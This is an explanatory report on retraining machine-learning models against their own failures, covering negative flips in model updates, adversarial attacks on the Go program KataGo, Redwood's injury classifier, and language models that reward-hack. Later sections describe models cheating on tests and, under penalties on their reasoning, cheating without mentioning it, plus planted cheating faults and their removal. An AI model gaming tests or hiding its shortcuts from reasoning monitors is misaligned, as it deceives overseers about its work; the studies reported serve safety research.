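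An update meant to improve security can also remove protection from particular inputs. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied seven published image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to cause a mistake. They simulated updates by replacing one classifier with a more resistant one. Each time, attacks succeeded on roughly 2% to 6% of the test images where they had failed against the old classifier.

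In the worst case listed, the replacement model resisted attacks on 144 of the 2,000 test images where the earlier model had failed, but it failed on 126 others that the earlier model had seemed to resist, for a net gain of 18. The attack program could find successful attacks but could not prove that none existed, so the earlier model may already have been vulnerable on some of the 126.

Newer models still fail on some items that their predecessors got right. Sheng and Lu's updates all raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, the old versions solved 43 to 125 of the problems that the researchers could score, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that judge how well a document answers a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged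 5.7% of the items that 3.1 had judged correctly.

Flips do not necessarily become rarer over repeated rounds of retraining. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) repeatedly added newly labelled images to the training data and retrained the model. Accuracy kept rising. The negative flip rate between rounds fell on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, but rose on CIFAR-100, which has 100. They suggest that, with so few examples of each CIFAR-100 class, every new batch moves the class boundaries further.

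### Training methods that limit flips

Any method for limiting flips faces a constraint that follows from the arithmetic above:

new error rate = old error rate − share fixed + share broken

If two candidate updates have the same accuracy, the one that breaks fewer inputs must also fix fewer. A method can avoid this trade-off only by making the new version more accurate.

**Distillation from the old model** trains the new version to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues' method has three steps:

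1. Run the old model on every training input and record its score for each class.
2. Train the new model with the usual loss plus a penalty for scores that differ from the old ones.
3. Increase the penalty on inputs that the old model got right.

The penalty is

Σᵢ (α + β · 1[f_old(xᵢ) = yᵢ]) · ½‖z_new(xᵢ) − z_old(xᵢ)‖²

where z is the list of scores. With α = 1 and β = 5, an input that the old model got right counts six times as much as one it got wrong. In the experiment that trained ResNet-18 twice, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate by only 0.2 points. Raising β to 20 backfired, with more flips than ordinary training and a higher error rate.

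Because α is above zero, the new model also learns to copy the old model's mistakes. When Yan and colleagues moved from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, distillation cut the share of broken images from 4.9% to 2.9%, but it also cut the share of fixed images from 9.3% to 6.8%. Distillation may therefore help preserve a fault that developers are retraining the model to remove.

The results elsewhere were mixed:

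- **Language tasks.** Distillation lowered Xie and colleagues' average negative flip rate by 30.6% when only the seed changed and by 36.3% when they moved to a larger network. More than half of the second reduction came from one task with only about 300 test examples. In the seed-only update, the rate rose on two of the seven tasks.
- **Malware.** On a second collection of apps, distillation cut the negative flip rate for malware from 2.92% to 1.75%. But the share of malware detected fell from 84.9% to 81.3%, so the detector let more malware through overall.
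- **Resistance to attacks.** In one of Angioni and colleagues' updates, distillation on ordinary images reduced negative flips from 3.3% to 1.1%. But attacks then succeeded on 84% of images, up from 41%, because this training included no attacked images. The researchers' own method, which does include them, kept resistance nearly unchanged on average but reduced newly successful attacks by only 0.18 points.

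**Ensembles** combine the outputs of several separately trained networks, which cancels out some of the random effects of each seed. When Yan and colleagues used 16 copies of ResNet-18 as the old version and another 16 as the new one, the negative flip rate was 1.70%, but this requires running 16 networks instead of one. On the GLUE tasks, a vote among five networks cut the average rate by 55.9% when only the seed changed, but by just 20.6% in the move to a larger network. Averaging can remove random differences between training runs, but it has less effect on systematic differences between designs.

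**Weight interpolation** is much cheaper. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, continue training from the old weights on the old and new data together, then mix the two sets of weights:

θ = α · θ_old + (1 − α) · θ_new

Raising α reduces flips but eventually lowers accuracy. Developers can try different values without retraining, and the interpolated network runs as fast as a single network. On commands to a voice assistant, ordinary retraining had a negative flip rate of 3.3%. Interpolation cut it to 1.4% at the same accuracy of 83.4%.

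The two networks must have the same layout, and the new one must start from the old weights. Otherwise the mixture can have a high loss and perform badly. Interpolation also failed to help when the researchers added a fourth topic to a news classifier that had covered only three. Because interpolation moves the weights part of the way back, it can undo a fix that the new weights had barely achieved, so developers need to rerun the saved failures on the mixture.

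**Margin-preserving training** deals with updates that add new classes. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, explain that adding classes crowds the existing ones and shrinks their margins. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a reference network on all the classes in the ordinary way.
2. Train the final network with a fixed bonus, k, added to the scores of the new classes. To recognise an old class, the network now has to beat the new classes by a wider margin.
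3. During the same training, distil from the old network to protect the old classes and from the reference network to help with the new ones.
4. Remove the bonus when training ends. The old classes keep their wider margins.

In an update from 500 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, the negative flip rate on the old classes fell from 9.15% to about 6%. In a CIFAR-100 update from 50 to 100 classes, it fell from 14.04% to 9.26%. The method requires an extra training run and a suitable value of k for each dataset. Its central idea also depends on new classes, so it doesn't directly apply when developers only add saved failures from existing classes.

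The table compares one experiment for each method. The fixed shares follow from the published error rates and negative flip rates.

| Method | Update | Share broken, without → with | Share fixed, without → with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (Yan and colleagues) | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 4.9% → 2.9% | 9.3% → 6.8% | Error rate 0.5 points higher |
| Ensemble of 16 (Yan and colleagues) | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 4.9% → 1.6% | 9.3% → 5.5% | 16 networks to train and run |
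| Weight interpolation (Schumann and colleagues) | More voice-assistant data | 3.3% → 1.4% | 4.9% → 3.0% | Same layout, starting from the old weights |
| Margin-preserving training (Ricci and colleagues) | 500 to 1,000 classes | 9.2% → 6.1% | 6.3% → 7.0% | An extra training run and tuning |

Margin-preserving training was the only method that broke fewer inputs and also fixed more, because it also made the new network more accurate on the old classes. In the ensemble experiment, the old version was also an ensemble and had fewer errors to fix, so the fixed share is not directly comparable.

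Developers can also keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests. In their three cases, the better warning signal caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips, but accuracy clearly improved in only one. Sending a request back to the old model can also lose an answer that the new model had improved.

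### What a regression set protects

None of these methods reduced flips to zero, so developers also need to check each new version. After every update, they rerun a **regression set**, a collection of inputs that often includes past failures. Xie and colleagues first aimed to train the new model to have no negative flips on such a set. That condition is hard to enforce during training because the number of flips changes in jumps, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow. They instead used a distillation penalty, which discourages flips but does not forbid them.

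Yan and colleagues found negative flips even among the training images, at a higher rate than among the test images.

Developers can still enforce the strict rule after training by rejecting any version that fails on the set. Suppose the set has 100 inputs and each has an independent 3% chance of flipping from right to wrong in any retraining run. A run passes with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%, so developers would need about 21 runs on average. The version that passes is right on all 100 inputs, but under these assumptions it still gets wrong about 3% of the other inputs that the earlier version got right. In practice, similar inputs tend to flip together, so a pass is some evidence that the new version is also right on inputs similar to the saved ones, but much weaker evidence about other inputs.

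A small set of saved inputs can miss new failures, even within the failure region of a fault that developers have already fixed. For example, if the region contains 1,000 inputs and the set includes 10 of them, an update that breaks 20 of the 1,000 at random will leave all 10 passing about 82% of the time.

A low negative flip rate doesn't fill this gap, because it is an average. A rate of 1% could mean that every input has a 1% chance of flipping in each update, or that the same kind of input, making up 1% of the total, breaks every time. In the first case, a given answer has about a 39% chance of breaking at least once over 50 updates. In the second, most answers are safe, but every update affects the same group of users. A statistical bound from fresh tests also limits only the average, and a single new fault can be dangerous, like the driving fault that an update introduced in Waymo's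 cars. Protecting a particular input requires checking it after every update, or using a repair method that provably leaves its answer unchanged.

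## KataGo: a Go program retrained against the moves that beat it

Random testing and routine updates reveal failures by chance, but an opponent in a game can search for them deliberately. KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human on equal terms, has gone through several rounds of attack and retraining. Since December 2022, its developers have been retraining it against a simple trick that beats it, and researchers have trained new opponents to attack the retrained versions.

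### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a whole group by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The search tries promising sequences of moves, runs the network on the positions they lead to, and uses the results to pick a move. Researchers measure the amount of search in **visits**, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. More visits can correct the network's mistakes, so a win rate against KataGo is hard to interpret without the number of visits.

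KataGo's network takes a board position as input and learns from games that the program plays against itself. The failures of interest are blunders that lose the game. To retrain the network on a known weakness, developers start some of these games from positions where the weakness matters.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network, the adversary, to beat KataGo:

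1. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
2. When it searches, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but gave the adversary no access to its weights.
3. It starts against early versions of KataGo that do no search. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions and then to more visits.

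The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They did not need to retrain the network, because the rule blocks the bad move whatever the network outputs.

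The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a weakness that no simple rule covered. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring, called a **cyclic group**. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

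This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. Yet it loses to amateurs, so it does not win by playing Go well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage.

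### Retraining on cyclic positions, 2022 to 2024

From mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. They later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo searching at 32 visits per move. Even without search, KataGo beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website. A developer who tested KataGo only against the original adversary would have concluded that retraining had almost removed the fault.

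But Wang and colleagues then trained the same adversary further against the retrained networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but set them up slightly differently.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had been through a year of this retraining. A cyclic adversary with further training won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. They trained another adversary from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it found a different weakness.

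In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which Go's superko rule forbids. The adversary thus revives a group that had been as good as dead. The mistake is odd because the network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, above the 64 visits that Tseng and colleagues take as the threshold for superhuman play. It worked less well when KataGo searched more.

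In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The researchers then trained another cyclic adversary, which built larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The table lists these attacks in order. A GPU-day is one day of computing on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor. The share in the fourth column includes the computing used to train the earlier adversary that each new one started from.

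| KataGo network | Attack | New training (GPU-days) | Attacker's total compute as a share of KataGo's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits; 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 1,155 | 13% | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 1,098 | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 | Gift | about 1,700 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
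| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger rings | 293 | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |

These weaknesses seem to predate the retraining, although retraining can also create new faults. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained to beat that earlier network. So the earlier network already mishandled the larger rings, but nobody had found this fault yet. KataGo's developer also found that older networks misjudged positions from the gift attack.

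### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers used few cyclic positions because they also wanted to preserve its strength in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive method, called iterated adversarial training. They started from the June 2022 network and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate stops improving. These games made up 18% of the total, and the rest were ordinary self-play.
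2. Freeze the new KataGo and train the adversary further until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its computing budget.

Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, winning over 95% of games at 256 visits. It could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, probably because the training data still included games against them.

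The ninth version was still vulnerable. The adversary from the last round, which KataGo had not been trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained a new adversary from an early, non-cyclic starting point, without access to the eight intermediate versions of KataGo. It found another cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program.

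That percentage understates the compute used by the attack relative to the defence. The new adversary took 1,401 GPU-days to train. The defended program's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 21,681 for KataGo's original training, which leaves about 6,600 for the defence, so the attack used roughly a fifth as much compute as the defence did. Most of those 6,600 GPU-days went on finding attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to resist them took 282.

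Iterated training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the ninth version. Tseng and colleagues had expected some loss of strength. They had switched off several features of KataGo's normal training, which may have contributed.

The new adversary's results also show why a failed search for counterexamples proves little. It won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and it had stopped improving in training. Another adversary, trained from the original cyclic one, won 91% at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. The last-round adversary won 59% against the same program at 4,096 visits, so someone who had tried only the other two might have wrongly concluded that enough search made the ninth version nearly safe.

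The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat, which made those versions look robust. The adversary from the last round later beat all of them. These adversaries are falsifiers, meaning they search for faults, and their weak results reflected how well their training had gone as well as how well KataGo could defend.

### Testing a different architecture

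KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points on the board. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on larger groups. Other strong Go programs that lost to cyclic attacks, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, also used convolutional networks.

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, a design in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly within a layer. It learned only from its own games, so it could not have copied the fault from KataGo. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

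The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits, although it had never played against that program and is so weak that amateurs beat it. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Including its original training, the adversary took more than four times as much compute to train as the transformer program, which took 563 GPU-days.

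The result shows that the fault can occur without convolution, although a much deeper transformer might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots may never have to learn how ring-shaped groups can be captured.

### What the network learned from the attacks

A person who understands one cyclic attack can probably stop them all by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. Across the nine rounds, the adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, which hardly changed the difficulty for a human. KataGo learned to handle the variants in its training games, but a new variant could still beat it.

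Retraining changed how the network processes rings, but it did not produce a rule that works for rings in general. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity differed strongly in a few places in the 26th layer. When they compared the original network with a retrained one on the closed ring, they found a similar pattern of differences.

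It is hard to tell from KataGo's play alone whether the cyclic attacks all exploit one fault or several related ones. If there is one fault, its failure region includes positions with many kinds of rings, and retraining fixed the kinds covered in the training data. The gift attack seems to exploit a separate fault, since it doesn't depend on a ring.

### Why random-sampling bounds do not apply

Random tests can bound a program's failure rate only on inputs drawn from the tested distribution, and an adversary can choose other inputs. If retraining cut cyclic blunders from one ordinary game in 100,000 to one in 10 million, a test of 3 million ordinary games would probably reveal none. An adversary that learned to steer the game towards the remaining blunders could still win most of its games.

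Testing against a known adversary supports a claim only about that adversary. The gift adversary won none of its 200 games against the May 2024 network, so the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its win rate at 512 visits. That bound does not apply to the adversary with the larger rings, which produces different positions.

Training makes an adversary much more efficient than random testing at finding rare faults. Random testing finds them at the same low rate however long it goes on, whereas an adversary that wins one game by chance becomes more likely to play the same way again. But the adversary can also get stuck on one variant of a fault and miss others. Retraining against an adversary ends when the researchers run out of money or ideas, whereas a loop with a verifier can end in a proof.

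### Whether much more training would be enough

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay about the attacks, set out two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. Or it might have so many misjudgements that a new adversary could always find another, however many the developers fixed.

Some evidence suggests that further retraining could help. Wang and colleagues needed more computing for each percentage point of win rate against the retrained network than against the original, and they thought it plausible that "much more adversarial training" could make the computing needed to exploit KataGo impractical. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining had left it fewer possible attacks. They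 also think that training a Go program on a large enough collection of attacks may fully defend it, and they suggest looking for more efficient ways to produce those attacks.

At 4,096 visits, no later adversary matched the original's 97% win rate, but the retrained networks did not become steadily harder to beat. The best cyclic attack at that setting won 47% of games against the May 2023 network, 65% against the December 2023 network and 75% against the May 2024 network. The last of these attacks needed the least new training, and the researchers stopped training it while its win rate was still rising. The three figures are not directly comparable, because the later networks had a different design and the researchers changed their training methods.

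Even if the hopeful view is right, it means only that finding the remaining failures would take too much computation. That would be enough for many uses of a Go program, but it would not show that the fault was gone, and a more efficient search method could make the attacks practical again.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo networks up to May 2024. They left out a larger series that KataGo began releasing that month, because attacking it would have required changes to their software. No comparable test of the newer networks seems to have followed.

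KataGo's training website announced another very strong, larger network on April 8, 2026, and began using it to generate self-play games. The site rates networks on about 2 million games, all between KataGo networks, so a higher rating is not evidence that a network resists an adversary better. In an undated notice, AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo has since released a stronger design based on transformers. The earlier transformer experiment gives little reason to assume that the new design alone will fix the cyclic weakness.

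People have beaten KataGo in 2026, but those wins don't settle whether it is still vulnerable to cyclic attacks. On July 21, the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo completed a 2–1 match win with a two-stone advantage in each game. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the deciding game as a quiet contest for territory, which does not sound like a cyclic attack.

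A month later, the former world number one Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), published on August 20, reports the remark without giving test results or naming a current program. Ke may have been describing the earlier attacks, in which a human had won despite the same handicap.

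## Language models trained against their own failures

Language models write text, and developers increasingly use them as agents to operate software. People can search for these models' failures as deliberately as researchers attacked KataGo, but a harmful sentence or a dishonest solution is harder to recognise than a lost game. Developers have to rely on signs, such as what a model writes in a chat or in its notes to itself, and retraining can change those signs without removing the fault.

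### A filter for descriptions of injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tested how close retraining could bring a network to never failing. One language model continued short stories, and they trained a second network, a classifier, to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. The classifier failed when it let such a continuation through. They chose this task because people without special training can recognise a failure.

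They trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, about 10% of which contained injuries. Three rounds of attack and retraining followed:

1. Contractors wrote excerpts that they thought contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. This added 1,492 training examples, although the people who labelled them found an injury in only 46%.
2. GPT-3, an older language model, paraphrased these excerpts. The researchers kept the versions that the classifier still accepted, which added 12,514 examples.
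3. Contractors used software that marked influential words and suggested replacements. This added 4,904 examples.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. They removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts each time so that any improvement would come from the kind of examples, not their number.

Contractors using the software took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without the software, they took 20 and 44 minutes. Retraining had made failures harder to find, but at 26 minutes each, one contractor could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day.

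Most of the remaining failures seem to predate the retraining, because the excerpts that beat the last classifier worked nearly as well against the earlier ones. These failures also tended to be milder than those found earlier. One excerpt that beat the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while one that beat the last only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers with the same software, they found more serious failures, including direct injuries, so the mildness partly reflected how the contractors searched.

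Random testing showed none of this progress. On 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the first classifier missed two injuries and the three later ones missed three, two and two. For this test, the researchers blocked every excerpt that the classifier scored at 0.2% or higher for injury, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. This strict threshold explains most of the low miss rate, since the first classifier did just as well without any retraining. With two misses in 2,447 injuries, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about one in 390, far from the near-zero rate the researchers wanted.

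Ziegler and colleagues concluded that retraining had made the classifier more resistant to similar attacks but had not eliminated failures, and that preventing every catastrophic failure may be impossible with current techniques. They called for stronger attacks and better ways to measure very low failure rates. Their classifier was small even for 2022, and they expected larger models to do much better but still leave developers in "qualitatively the same situation".

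### Safety training that covers chat but not agents

The contractors attacked the classifier on the task it was built for, but a chatbot that becomes an agent is given a different task. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system or a database, that works through a job in several steps. Most research on safety training has dealt with chat, where safety usually means refusing harmful requests.

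*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) linked reward hacking to bad behaviour in other situations. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but bad behaviour remained in agentic tasks. The failure region included both kinds of input, but the retraining data covered only chat. Testing on chat prompts would not have revealed the remaining bad behaviour.

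Working at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's experiments with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The models consistently learned to cheat, but they misbehaved severely outside the training tasks in only some tests. How far this kind of fault spreads may therefore depend on the model and the details of its training.

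*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that the gap is a general problem, because current safety methods focus on language models by themselves, while the software around an agent changes the situation substantially. It adds that nobody yet knows how large the gap usually is.

Plaut (2026) offers some evidence in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, which uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the agent's tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but need care. In one, a user asks the agent to give a patient a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying how much. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, guessed 1,500 milligrams and changed the patient's record.

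All 19 open models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, between 1.2 and 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. GPT-5 scored 2.6. Developers had already given safety training to the four models that Plaut later retrained. Learning to refuse harmful requests would not have helped with the metformin task, because the right response is to ask for the dose.

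Plaut then trained those four models directly on agentic tasks. Each training example paired two attempts at the same task, one of which had scored at least two points higher for safety, and the training made the models more likely to act like the safer attempt. After training on 72 of the tasks, the models were much safer on the other 72, and Qwen now asked the user to confirm the dose.

However, the safer models were consistently less helpful across all the versions Plaut trained. Training for safety and helpfulness at once did not solve this problem, even though some attempts in the data were both safe and helpful, such as those in which an agent looked up the information it needed before acting.

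*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared networks that learned to imitate a safe teacher with networks that learned to imitate one that ignored safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the behaviour learned from the safe teacher was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks from the same collection. The study attributes this partly to the complicated way safe behaviour depends on the task.

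Two of Plaut's other tasks illustrate this. In one, an agent has to free up disk space and should check which files matter before it deletes any. In the other, an agent has to send firefighters to a burning building and should follow the emergency procedure at once. An agent that had learned to ask the user before every action would do well on the first task and badly on the second. Adding agentic examples to the retraining data can close part of the gap, but according to the study, more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough.

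### When the sign of a fault fades

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If training penalises those signs, a model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. Developers subtract 0.5 points whenever the written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The average scores are then:

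- honest attempt: 0.6
- shortcut that the reasoning mentions: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- shortcut that the reasoning does not mention: 1

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so it favours the silent shortcut. If the developers could instead detect shortcuts in the program itself and subtract the 0.5 points on that basis, both kinds of shortcut would score 0.5 and the honest attempt would score higher.

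Google reported a real case in October 2026, when Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented the company's safety work on a new model. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. The full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes what happened in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Over the course of training:

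- words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features of the solutions that are associated with cheating became 26% more common
- the share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

Cheating had probably increased, but a developer who counted only the words would have concluded that it was declining. If the 26% rise reflects the true amount of cheating, every 100 cases at the start became 126 by the end, with silent cases rising from about 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones falling from about 89 to 80. The word count fell much further than the number of openly mentioned cases, perhaps because the model wrote less about each one.

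In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the amount of writing about cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although it comes from one pair of runs.

A model's reasoning may not reveal its cheating, even when penalties for cheating don't apply to the reasoning. Golechha and colleagues added a standard penalty, unrelated to cheating, that keeps a model's outputs close to those of the original model. Their models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described solving the problem properly. A likely explanation is that the original model normally wrote that kind of reasoning, so the penalty discouraged anything else.

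Saved failures are also less useful as tests after this kind of retraining. If testers recorded a failure as "the reasoning mentions a shortcut", the retrained model can pass by taking the same shortcut without mentioning it. Developers need to check the result in a way that did not influence the training, such as inspecting the finished program. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps its test items private for this reason. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on 25 kinds of ordinary task. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, added in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so current models still cheat often enough for the tests to measure it.

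### Whether trained-out behaviour returns

Developers usually continue to train a model for other purposes after retraining it on its failures. Even when the retraining has changed the model's behaviour, this later training can undo the change, just as an update to an image classifier can bring back old errors.

Plaut tested this by training the safer agents a second time, for helpfulness alone, and measuring how much of the safety gain survived:

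persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

S_safe is the safety score after safety training only, S_help after helpfulness training only, and S_both after safety training followed by helpfulness training. If the scores were 2.5, 1.5 and 2.34, persistence would be 0.84 / 1.0, or 84%.

The measured average was also 84%, with results between 64% and 105% for individual models and settings. Plaut had expected helpfulness training to undo most of the gain, as earlier studies of chat had found. When the order was reversed, safety training removed nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness, so the models could lose what they had learned. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo much.

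He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, planted a fault so that they could follow it through removal and further training. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong option. They measured cheating as the share of questions that the model got right without the hint but answered with the hinted option when the hint was there. This share rose from 26.1% in the original model to 70.3% after the training.

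They then tried to remove the fault with 1,000 new questions that included hints, using several methods:

- **Fine-tuning** trained the model on worked answers that ignored the hint.
- **Reinforcement learning** had the model write several answers to each question, then made the correct ones more likely and the planted ones less likely.
- **PEARL**, the researchers' own method, also used reinforcement learning but started some answers from the middle. It took answers by the cheating model, cut them off at random points, and rewarded the model for continuing to the right answer.

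A model that has mostly stopped cheating rarely begins a dishonest answer, so it gets little training in recovering from one. PEARL uses the cut-off answers to provide that training.

The researchers then trained the repaired models further. Some received 6,000 examples of reasoning unrelated to the hints, as they might in ordinary development. Others received up to 2,000 new examples of cheating.

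| Cheating by GPT-OSS-20B | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| After removal | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| After 6,000 unrelated examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| After 2,000 examples of cheating | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |

Further training on unrelated data roughly doubled the rate with every method, although nothing in that data taught the model to cheat. The test had 200 questions, and the model got a little over half of them right without a hint, so the rise after fine-tuning was only from about 7 questions to 12. The original model also already followed hints 26.1% of the time, so the further training may have revived that habit rather than the planted one.

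The cheating rates after training on 2,000 examples of cheating show that a low rate immediately after a repair is a poor guide to how well the repair will last. Fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning looked successful at first, yet both models ended up cheating more than the original model had before anyone taught it to. These high rates do not show that the fault had survived the repair, because the 2,000 examples taught it again.

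Which method lasted best also depended on the model. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, had a cheating rate of 3.9%, and unrelated training raised it only to 4.5%. With 2,000 examples of cheating, fine-tuning held up better than PEARL.

He and colleagues also planted a broader fault by training GPT-OSS-20B on code with security holes. As earlier research had found, this led to harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting expired medicines to a bored user. Fine-tuning on general safety examples reduced the rate of harmful answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, and PEARL reduced it to 1.0%. Further training on unrelated reasoning barely changed these rates. After 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 14.8% in the fine-tuned model but stayed below 2% with PEARL.

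The main test of this broad fault used only eight questions, with 100 answers to each, and another language model judged the answers. Such measurements can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models into and out of this misbehaviour. The models seemed to recover quickly, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. A repair that seems to work may therefore have changed the style of the answers more than the fault.

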